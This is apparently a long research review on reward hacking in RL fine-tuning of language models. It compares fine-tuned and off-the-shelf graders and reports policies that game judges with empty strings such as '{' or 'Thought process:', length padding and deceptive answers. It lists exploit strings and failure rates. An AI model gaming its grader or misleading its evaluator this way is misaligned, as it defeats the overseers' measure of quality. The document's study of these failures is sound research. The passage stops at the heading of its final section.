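The experiments used a 1.5B policy, seven checkers and math problems with whole-number answers. The policy rarely wrote degenerate strings on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matching any of the 14 patterns studied. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%. This let them vary how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing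 how often a checker accepted it.

A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that used it, were wrong and fooled the checker rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6 of the 12, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often came first in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in these runs. Exploitation also began earlier at higher exposures, at roughly step 280/x for an exposure of x, which is about step 88 for an exposure of 3.2.

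The researchers also recorded predictions based on exposure for ten more runs. Six runs used only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the predictions were right about the first exploit and the range of steps in which it appeared in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one pattern, and the predictions were right about the first exploit in three. Blocking the pattern that had come first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy found another.

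These results help explain why the fine-tuned checker failed although it was more accurate. On 1,000 of the policy's own answers, half of them correct, its accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the base model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs. They exploited the base model in one run, the only one in which a pattern's exposure to the base model exceeded 1.92. Even accuracy on the policy's own answers did not reveal this failure, because a pattern that makes up 2% of those answers hardly changes the overall figure.

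Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern makes up most of each group, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other answers have to exceed. A pattern that the checker accepts more often can then take over, provided the policy still writes it. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although the second pattern's exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46. A developer who removes only the top-ranked loophole should therefore expect the policy to exploit another.

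The figure of 1.92 comes from runs of 300 steps with 256 samples each and isn't a general safety limit. The experiments also don't explain how a policy starts writing "{" without being taught to, as happened in Huang and colleagues' runs. Those runs were longer, used 8,192 samples per step and started from a model with no instruction tuning. Any of these differences could have given rare strings more chance to appear.

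#### Why hard prompts matter

Every exploit in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the base policy solved about 17% of the time. On easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become exploits. This difference comes from how GRPO turns rewards into training signals.

Suppose the checker accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight. An accepted answer has a reward of 1, which is 1 − q above the average. GRPO divides this by the sample standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7), so each accepted answer gets an advantage of

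√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

Early in training, the checkers that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of about 1.87 on hard problems and 0.70 on easy ones. On a hard problem, a "{" may be the only accepted answer in its group, and so the only one that training reinforces.

Rejection matters as well. A rejected answer gets −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), which is −0.47 on the hard problems and −1.25 on the easy ones. For the fine-tuned checker, which accepts "{" 63% of the time, the average effect of writing it is

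hard: 0.63 × 1.87 − 0.37 × 0.47 ≈ +1.0

easy: 0.63 × 0.70 − 0.37 × 1.25 ≈ 0.0

On easy problems, then, "{" does no better than an ordinary answer, so training doesn't favor it. The same calculation for the untuned model, which accepts "{" 13% of the time, gives about −0.2 even on hard problems, so training against that model would discourage the string on average. A "{" can still be favored in a group where every other answer fails.

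This also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The pattern with the highest exposure there had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the checker accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern offered almost no advantage. Lyu and colleagues found that a score that subtracts the overall acceptance rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

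The hard and easy problems came partly from different datasets, so they differed in more than difficulty. But if difficulty is the main cause, a checker that seemed safe on easy problems could fail when the developer moves the policy to harder ones.

### Size, fine-tuning and format

Huang and colleagues also tested checkers directly, without training a policy. They paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of bogus answer, including single symbols, random characters and unsupported claims to be correct. The table lists some of the checkers and the percentage of these answers each one accepted.

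| Checker | Single symbols | Random characters | Claims of authority | Average of all 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B reasoning model | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 12.3 |
| Its fine-tuned version | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B (fine-tuned) | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 7.7 |
| xVerify, 0.5B (fine-tuned) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| xVerify, 3B (fine-tuned) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
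| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 8.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (general) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (math model) | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 12.0 |

The smallest checker in the table was the hardest to fool. On average, the 72B math model was fooled almost as often as the untuned 1.5B model. Fine-tuning made the 1.5B model easier to fool on average but halved how often it accepted random characters. The policy still learned to exploit random characters.

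An average over a kind of answer can also hide individual strings that fool the checker far more often. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of single symbols in this test, but it accepted "{" on 69% of problems when Lyu and colleagues tested that symbol separately. A policy can exploit a checker with just one such symbol, so an audit has to test strings individually.

xVerify is a family of small models that another team fine-tuned to compare answers. It is discriminative in the sense that matters here, because it gives a one-word verdict with no reasoning first. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the 0.5B version accepted none of the 14 test strings on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was 0.985, slightly above that of the 1.5B checker that policies exploited in all three hard runs.

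Huang and colleagues used the 3B version in their own training run, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for all 550 steps. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint trained with the untuned 1.5B model. This is only one run, but it continued 100 steps past the point where the other fine-tuned checker had failed.

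The researchers offer two reasons why discriminative checkers might be safer. These checkers produce no reasoning that a bogus answer could lead astray, and training on right-or-wrong labels may teach them to ignore irrelevant text. Both reasons are plausible, but no experiment isolates them, and xVerify also differs from the hacked checker in its base model, prompt and training data.

#### Large judges that accept "Thought process:"

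Leaving out the reasoning isn't enough to keep a judge from being fooled. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked general models for only a yes or no in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, and some were extremely easy to fool.

Researchers found the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy was a 7B model, and the checker was Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model that had the reference answer for every question but was not fine-tuned for the task. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and at the end 94% of its answers to new questions consisted of the words "Thought process:". The checker judged about 90% of the policy's empty answers correct.

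The researchers then tested ten such answers on five sets of questions. Some were punctuation marks or a blank space, and the rest were phrases that open a solution, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Fine-tuned to check answers | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | no | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 66.8% | 90.9% |
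| GPT-4o | no | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | no | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | no | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | yes | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM, 7B | yes | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning helped in this comparison. Multi-sub RM, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that another team fine-tuned on 160,000 labelled answers, accepted the bogus answers about a tenth as often as the original model. Its labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which was itself very easy to fool. Multi-sub RM probably avoided most of that weakness because Qwen2.5-72B had labelled ordinary answers, on which it was usually right.

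A checker's worst cases matter more for training than its average accuracy, because optimization pushes the policy toward answers the checker wrongly accepts. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of AIME problems. It held up in three training runs by Huang and colleagues, but perhaps only because their policies never wrote the phrase often enough for training to reinforce it.

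#### The question in the prompt

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the bogus answers in Zhao and colleagues' study and 1.2% in Huang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different strings, but the difference in prompts probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues included the question in the checker's prompt, while Huang and colleagues left it out for general models. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the share of bogus answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder math set. On general reasoning questions, where the checker may need the question to interpret the answer, one of the two rates fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

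Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model given the question tends to solve it and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. If so, a capable model could approve "Thought process:" because its own solution matches the reference answer. This would also explain an odd pattern within the Qwen family. False acceptances were lowest at 0.5B, where the model was poor at checking answers in general, rose at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B.

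Asking for reasoning had no consistent effect. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The 1.5B model and its fine-tuned version also received different prompts, which complicates the comparison between them. The untuned model's prompt left out the question, which the fine-tuned version's prompt contained, and added an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. Lyu and colleagues kept both prompts. So part of the difference between accepting "{" on 63% and on 13% of problems may come from the prompts rather than the fine-tuning. Neither study reports testing both models with the same prompt.

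#### Newer general models

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026, was the newest and largest of the seven checkers that Lyu and colleagues trained policies against. It almost never accepted 13 of the 14 strings, but it accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. At a 2% rate, that would be an exposure of 4.3, higher than for the fine-tuned 1.5B checker. Before training, the researchers correctly predicted that a policy which seldom wrote "{" would not exploit this checker.

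They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, another general model from 2026. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other strings. The researchers chose not to train with it because they expected no exploitation. The strings that fooled the general judges of 2024 and 2025 may therefore rarely fool current ones. But all 14 patterns came from published studies, and a newer model may have weaknesses that nobody has documented.

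### Training a checker on the strings

Zhao and colleagues repaired their checker by adding examples of the problem to its training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write full solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically describe what the solution will do without giving an answer, so they labelled them all as incorrect answers. They then added them to the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again.

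The resulting checker, Master-RM, accepted the ten bogus answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. None of the ten was in its training data. It learned to reject punctuation marks, although the added examples were all sentences. A 32B version did slightly worse, averaging 0.8%.

The checker lost little or no accuracy on ordinary answers, though the extra negative examples could have made it too strict. Its accuracy was 94.5% on a benchmark for answer checkers and 84.4% on a harder version, compared with 95.0% and 82.5% for Multi-sub RM. On 500 answers the researchers labelled by hand, its agreement with their labels was 0.90 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

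This is good evidence that a modest amount of targeted data can remove a known weakness from a small grader.

However, the researchers didn't train a policy against the repaired checker. Optimization might find an exploit other than an empty opening, such as a fake system message or a plausible wrong number. New variants of known strings are also easy to find. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the three English ones among the original ten, and found that "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems. They report results for these variants only on GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether Master-RM resists them.

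### Graders that score each step

*Process reward models*, another kind of fine-tuned grader for math, score every step of a solution instead of comparing the final answer with a reference. Policies hacked these graders just as thoroughly, even though a model that scores each step should be able to reject a solution that contains no reasoning.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5B policy on AIME 2024 problems, with one of two such graders as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5B grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's 7B grader, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

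The policy trained with the Qwen grader gave the same answer to everything: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This grader looks for the first mistake and scores a solution by its worst step. A solution of one harmless sentence contains no mistake, so it gets full marks.

The policy trained with the Skywork grader wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see what the grader was rewarding, the researchers had another model reword these solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, so 43% of the gain had come from style. The remaining 57% can't have come from much better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed near zero.

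Before these runs, Tiwari and colleagues had attacked both graders by searching for token sequences that raised the score of a flawed solution. With 100 added tokens, the Skywork grader's average score on such solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The Qwen grader's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44, so it seemed immune. But the attack left the flawed solution in place, where the grader could still find the mistake, while the policy could leave the solution out.

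## Trained against off-the-shelf graders in the same training loop

Researchers can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by training identical policies against two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned on labelled judgments and one left unchanged. Size and model family then can't explain a difference between the policies. Few experiments do this. The experiment with the 1.5B answer checker that accepted "{" comes close, but the fine-tuned and untuned versions had different prompts. Raychev and colleagues made the comparison with short stories, which have no reference answer.

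### Four graders with 4 billion parameters

A 32B gold model, trained on Reddit votes for 21,000 pairs of stories, labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its preferences from these labels. Fine-tuning greatly improved their static accuracy. For the 4B grader that reasons before its verdict, agreement with the gold model on held-out pairs rose from 60.0% to 83.2%.

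The researchers trained the policies with online DPO and saved new stories from each one every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The gold model compared the stories in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The table gives the ratings of four 4B policies, each trained with a different 4B grader.

| Grader's output | Rating | Fine-tuned grader | Off-the-shelf grader |
|---|---|---|---|
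| Direct verdict | Peak | 961 | 476 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | Peak | 803 | 542 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | Step 460 | 501 | 542 |

With direct verdicts, the fine-tuned grader's policy stayed ahead throughout the run. Its lead at the policies' peaks was 485 points, which implies that the gold model would prefer its stories about 94% of the time.

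With reasoning, the policy trained against the fine-tuned grader peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, slightly below the 542 of the policy trained against the off-the-shelf grader. Meanwhile, the fine-tuned grader's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 (on a separate scale). Gao and colleagues call this pattern overoptimization.

The reversal at the end is weak evidence, because there was only one run per grader and the fine-tuned grader's policy had led by 577 to 414 ten steps earlier. The fall from 803 is better evidence, because it is much larger than the swings between neighboring measurements.

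### Peak ratings, final ratings and onset

Training with the fine-tuned reasoning grader gave a peak rating 261 points higher than training with the off-the-shelf one, but a final rating 41 points lower. The peak rating measures the best policy a developer could get by stopping at the right moment, and the final rating measures what the developer gets by training for a fixed time.

The onset of overoptimization depends on when the peak occurs, which neither number shows. For the fine-tuned reasoning grader, onset was around step 320. The off-the-shelf grader's policy had its highest rating at step 460, almost at the end of its run, so its onset is unknown. That grader may be harder to exploit, or its policy may have learned too slowly to reach the kinds of stories on which the grader fails. At step 460 that policy was still rated far below where the other policy was at step 320, and a late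 onset is of little use if the policy hasn't improved much by then.

Stopping at the peak requires a separate measure of quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a generative reward model as the main reward in GRPO and tracking the policy with ratings from an in-house arena. With the first recipe, the policy's rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. With the second, the rating levelled off early. With the final recipe, it rose throughout training and finished above all the earlier runs. In one check, the arena predicted a win rate of 56.5% against GLM 5.2, close to the 56.3% from human raters.

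### More accurate graders that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues also compared the two kinds of fine-tuned grader in eight combinations of policy and grader size. The reasoning grader had higher static accuracy at every size, but the policy trained with the direct-verdict grader reached a higher peak in seven of the eight combinations.

| Policy | Grader | Lead of the direct-verdict grader's policy at its peak (95% interval) |
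|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

(These ratings come from a larger pool of policies, so they are not on the same scale as those above. A 4B policy with a fine-tuned, direct-verdict 4B grader peaks at 961 in the first pool and at 1,488 in this one.)

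Policies trained against the direct-verdict graders also lost fewer points between their peak and final ratings, an average of 60 compared with 130 for policies trained against the reasoning graders. The intervals in the table reflect uncertainty in the ratings but not the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of grader differ in training method (imitation or reinforcement learning) as well as in output. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, that reasoning graders trained better policies, possibly because their graders had first imitated a larger judge's reasoning.

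Comparing graders from a single training run removes this confound. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning grader at several points during its training and trained a policy against each version. The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the one saved after 300, even though its static accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%). Fine-tuning can evidently keep raising a grader's test score after it has stopped making the grader a better source of reward. But it is hard to generalize about the best stopping point from one experiment in which the two versions differed by three percentage points.

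#### Larger graders and larger policies

Increasing the grader's size helped even after it exceeded the policy's. With a 4B policy and direct verdicts, the peak rating was 1,488 for the 4B grader, 1,549 for the 8B and 1,719 for the 14B. Reasoning graders improved less consistently with size, and the 8B (1,507) outperformed the 14B (1,451). These results extend the trend that Gao and colleagues found in scalar reward models to fine-tuned graders that write their verdicts.

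Larger policies peaked sooner when trained with the fine-tuned 4B reasoning grader. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. The gap account predicts this pattern, but in Wang's results on grade-school math, the larger policy usually took longer to fool the judge. With the direct-verdict 4B grader, the 8B policy kept improving until step 450 and reached a rating of 1,736, the highest in the pool. The effect of a stronger policy therefore seems to depend on the grader, though larger policies may also peak sooner simply because they learn faster.

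Raychev and colleagues also varied β, which controls how close the policy stays to its starting point. With a direct-verdict grader, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 378 to 1,122. Over the 260 steps of that experiment, keeping the policy closer to its starting point reduced quality more than it protected it.

### The gold model's taste

The fine-tuned graders had learned from the gold model's own labels, which gave them an advantage unrelated to being hard to fool. Judging stories is partly a matter of taste. An off-the-shelf grader that rewarded a different style would have trained a policy to write in that style, and the gold model would have rated the result poorly. Some of the 485-point gap probably reflects the fine-tuned graders' closer match to the gold model's preferences. That match is useful to a developer whose labels express what users want, but it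 doesn't show that fine-tuned graders have fewer exploitable errors.

The gold model was a Qwen3 model that gave direct verdicts, like the graders that did best. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that fine-tuned models may revert to their original model's preferences when they judge unfamiliar stories. If so, the gold model and the direct-verdict graders could agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

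The second judge, the 235B version of Qwen3, preferred the best stories from the direct-verdict graders' policies to those from the reasoning graders' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. With 4B graders, the gold model's ratings imply that the direct-verdict side would win about 69% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40 (43%). With 14B graders, they imply about 82%, but it won 25 of 40 (63%). Both implied figures are above the second judge's 95% intervals. The second judge may be wrong about the stories, but it evidently found a much smaller advantage than the gold model did. This check covered only fine-tuned graders, so the comparison with off-the-shelf graders relies on the gold model alone.

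Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. When both the policy and the direct-verdict grader had 4B parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's peak shared the same opening line. A grader that is given two stories for one prompt can't detect that the policy opens its stories for other prompts the same way.

Every grader and policy was a Qwen3 model. A grader fine-tuned from another model family might lose some of this lead, since mismatched reward models did poorly in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

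### When fine-tuning adds new labels and when it doesn't

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on science questions with rubrics. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a *probe*, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token and predicts whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion met. The probes used for reinforcement learning needed only 500 labelled answers. They trained a 4B Qwen3 policy with GRPO against probes on models of four sizes and against a prompted 8B Qwen3 judge. GPT-4o scored the final policies.

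The middle column of the table shows agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed test set, measured by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. The probes in that test used a larger set of labels.

| Grader | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B with probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B with probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B with probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
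| 8B with probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, prompted | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B model with a probe trained a better policy than the prompted 8B judge, which took nearly 11 times as much judging time. But the 8B model with a probe trained a worse policy than the prompted 8B judge, despite agreeing with GPT-4o far more often.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many of the policy's answers near the maximum, leaving GRPO little difference between scores to learn from. Razin and colleagues describe the same weakness in graders whose scores are accurate but close together. If this is the cause, rescaling the scores might help the larger probes, unless the differences are too small to be informative.

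GPT-4o both labelled the probes' training data and scored the policies, so the probes had the same kind of advantage as Raychev and colleagues' fine-tuned graders. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the answers from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe over the untrained policy's answers on 72 of 100 questions. This confirms that training helped, but it doesn't compare the probe with the prompted judge.

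In an older experiment, the trained reward model had no advantage from outside labels, because all judgments came from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models in the study. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained two policies to summarize Reddit posts. For one, they collected PaLM 2 XS's preferences between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model of the same size on them, and used that reward model for reinforcement learning. For the other, they prompted PaLM 2 XS to rate each new summary from 1 to 10 and used the expected score as the reward.

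Human annotators preferred the directly rewarded policy's summaries to those of the policy trained with the reward model 60% of the time. They preferred the directly rewarded policy's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the reward model.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The reward model was trained on summaries by an early policy and may have become "stale" as the policy changed. It was also trained to copy the prompted model's preferences and may have lost information in doing so. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The two policies' rewards also came from different kinds of judgment, comparisons for one and ratings for the other.

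Staleness should affect Raychev and colleagues' fine-tuned graders too, because these were trained on human-written stories and then judged a policy's stories. Yet training against them reached much higher peaks than training against their off-the-shelf versions. Fine-tuning may help when the labels contain information that the prompted model lacks, and hurt when they only repeat its judgments. This reading fits all three experiments, but they differ in too many ways to establish it. The off-the-shelf graders were also small, and a frontier judge might already have much of the information that the labels added.

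### Changing the question instead of the model

An off-the-shelf grader can also do badly because of its prompt. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, found that small untuned models gave better rewards when they didn't have to judge the answer. In their method, FLIP, the grader is given only the answer and infers the instruction that produced it. The reward is the F1 score for word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one.

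Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" and the grader guesses "Explain why bread dough rises". Both have five words, and three of them match ("why", "bread" and "dough"), so precision and recall are both 3/5 and the reward is 0.6. An answer about cake recipes would lead to a worse guess and a lower reward. But a confident, wrong explanation of why dough rises could lead to the same guess as a correct one.

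The benchmark results reflect this limitation. The researchers tested 13 models with at most 8B parameters on four domains of *RewardBench 2*, where guessing scores 25%. FLIP averaged 59.6% on focus, where the wrong answers stray from the question, compared with 27.3% for the best judging method. It averaged only 27.9% on factuality and 27.2% on math.

The researchers then trained a 7B OLMo policy with GRPO, using the same untuned Qwen3 models either as FLIP graders or as judges that rate each answer. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks covering reasoning, science, math and instruction following.

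| Reward | 1.7B grader | 4B grader |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Judge's rating | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| FLIP | 64.6 | 64.9 |

Changing the question improved the policy trained against the 1.7B judge by 1.1 points, while replacing that judge with the 4B one improved it by 0.6. These differences are small. The experiment does not measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the researchers left out trained reward models.

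A policy could exploit FLIP by restating the prompt in its answer. On a fixed test where bad answers included a paraphrase of the prompt, FLIP remained more accurate than the judges facing similar attacks. That test doesn't rule out the exploit in a long training run, where a policy would have many chances to find a more effective restatement.

In *ACE-RL* (2025), changing what the judge was asked improved the policy more than doubling the judge's size. The 1.5B policy scored 44.6 on a writing benchmark before training, 59.6 after training with a 4B Qwen3 model as an ordinary judge, and 61.3 with an 8B judge. It reached 71.3 when the 4B model instead checked whether the answer met specific constraints.

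The format of the judge's verdict can also matter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used untuned judges with rubrics to train small policies on medical and science questions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced a better policy than marking it true or false in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where this judge's accuracy was checked, but they produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. An experiment that tries only one grading prompt with an off-the-shelf model may therefore understate what that model could do without fine-tuning.

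### A reward model that taught its policy to write too much

Fine-tuning can also introduce or preserve a bias that a policy learns to exploit. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared two fine-tuned graders in GRPO. PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 answers with quality ratings, scores the policy's answer against a reference answer. GRM-LLaMA-3B has 3 billion parameters, was trained on 80,000 comparisons and sees no reference answer. The paper also tested two simple measures of similarity to the reference, but no prompted judge.

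The larger grader rewarded length. By step 60, the 3B policy trained with it was writing answers of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens. After training, that policy's answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the policy trained with PrefBERT and 194 for the untrained policy.

GPT-4 rated the two trained policies almost equally, at 3.99 for GRM-LLaMA-3B's and 3.98 for PrefBERT's on a five-point scale. Four of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written which answer, gave them average ratings of 2.55 and 3.36. The untrained policy scored 3.21, so by human judgment the 3B grader had made its policy worse. (The figure of 3.36 is lower than the policy's average on each of the three datasets, which ranged from 3.5 to 3.6, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

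The reference answer may have kept PrefBERT from rewarding excess length, because it showed roughly how long a good answer should be. But the two graders also differed in size, architecture and training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. GPT-4's ratings suggest that a large prompted judge without a reference might not have stopped the policy from writing too much either.

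## Graders that reason before scoring, and policies that learn to deceive them

Graders that write out their reasoning before the verdict usually agree better with the reference labels than graders that give the verdict directly. Raychev and colleagues nonetheless got better-rated stories from policies trained with direct verdicts. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning graders worked better for training on general instructions. A much larger judge gave high ratings to the policies trained with their best reasoning graders, but not to any policy trained with a direct grader. However, when Liu and colleagues read the answers of one highly rated policy, they found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked.

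### The graders and their gold standard

The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers chose it partly because its weights are open and they could read and reuse its reasoning. They avoided using a Qwen3 model because all their graders were Qwen3 models, and a shared family might have biased the results.

The gold-standard grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 training examples from a public collection of varied instructions with answers by many models. The direct graders, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, were trained to output only the score. The reasoning graders, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were first trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning and scores, a step called *distillation*. The reinforcement learning that followed mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs,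 such as text that never stopped, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 other instructions from the same collection. They periodically used the gold standard to score each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out instructions. A full run took about 120 hours, and running a reasoning grader required as many GPUs as training the policy.

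### Direct graders failed at every size

Most policies trained with direct graders eventually earned the top score of 9 from their grader. The gold standard's scores peaked and then fell steeply for all three policies and all four grader sizes. Larger graders generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but even the 14B grader didn't prevent the fall.

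A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. The researchers trained the Llama policy against the 14B grader with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the reward at every weight they tried.

They also tried giving the 14B grader more guidance. The gold standard wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the grader used these rubrics both in its own training and while scoring the policy. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold standard by Krippendorff's alpha,

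α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which they multiplied by 100. The rubrics raised the untuned 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and the fine-tuned grader's from 87.8 to 89.7. The policies still hacked the grader.

### Equal agreement, opposite outcomes

With the distilled 4B and 8B reasoning graders, the gold standard's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. The table compares these graders with several others, including reasoning graders trained by reinforcement learning alone, without distillation.

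| Grader | How it learned | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | Scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | Scores | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Low |
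| 8B, medium-length reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, short reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement | 79.9 | Low |

Static agreement doesn't distinguish the graders whose policies scored well from the rest. A direct grader has the highest agreement in the table, but the policies hacked it. The two 4B reasoning graders differ by less than a point in agreement, but their policies ended at opposite extremes. Two of the 8B graders have the same agreement (85.99), but the distilled one trained policies that were rated higher, especially from Qwen2.5. The 738 test examples resembled the graders' training data rather than the answers a policy writes late in training.

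The last two graders in the table learned from the gold standard's reasoning at lower effort settings. Their reasoning averaged 200 and 43 tokens, compared with 982 for the main 8B grader. Policies trained with the short-reasoning grader earned high rewards from it sooner and hacked it more severely. But this grader's training data also differed, because Liu and colleagues kept only examples on which the gold standard gave the same score at lower effort as at high effort. This left 125,000 examples instead of about 165,000, and the filter probably removed many of the answers that take long reasoning to judge.

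Neither reasoning nor distillation was enough by itself. When the researchers used an unmodified Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, its own scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold standard's scores improved only a little. With the distilled 1.7B reasoning grader, the policies' gold scores peaked higher and then declined less than with its direct counterpart, but they still fell.

The pattern also held for graders that compared two answers instead of scoring one. The 8B direct grader chose the same answer as the gold standard 90.0% of the time, and the 8B reasoning grader did so 94.8% of the time. The Llama policy trained with the direct grader learned to hack it, while the policy trained with the reasoning grader scored highly under the gold standard.

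### What the highly rated policy had learned

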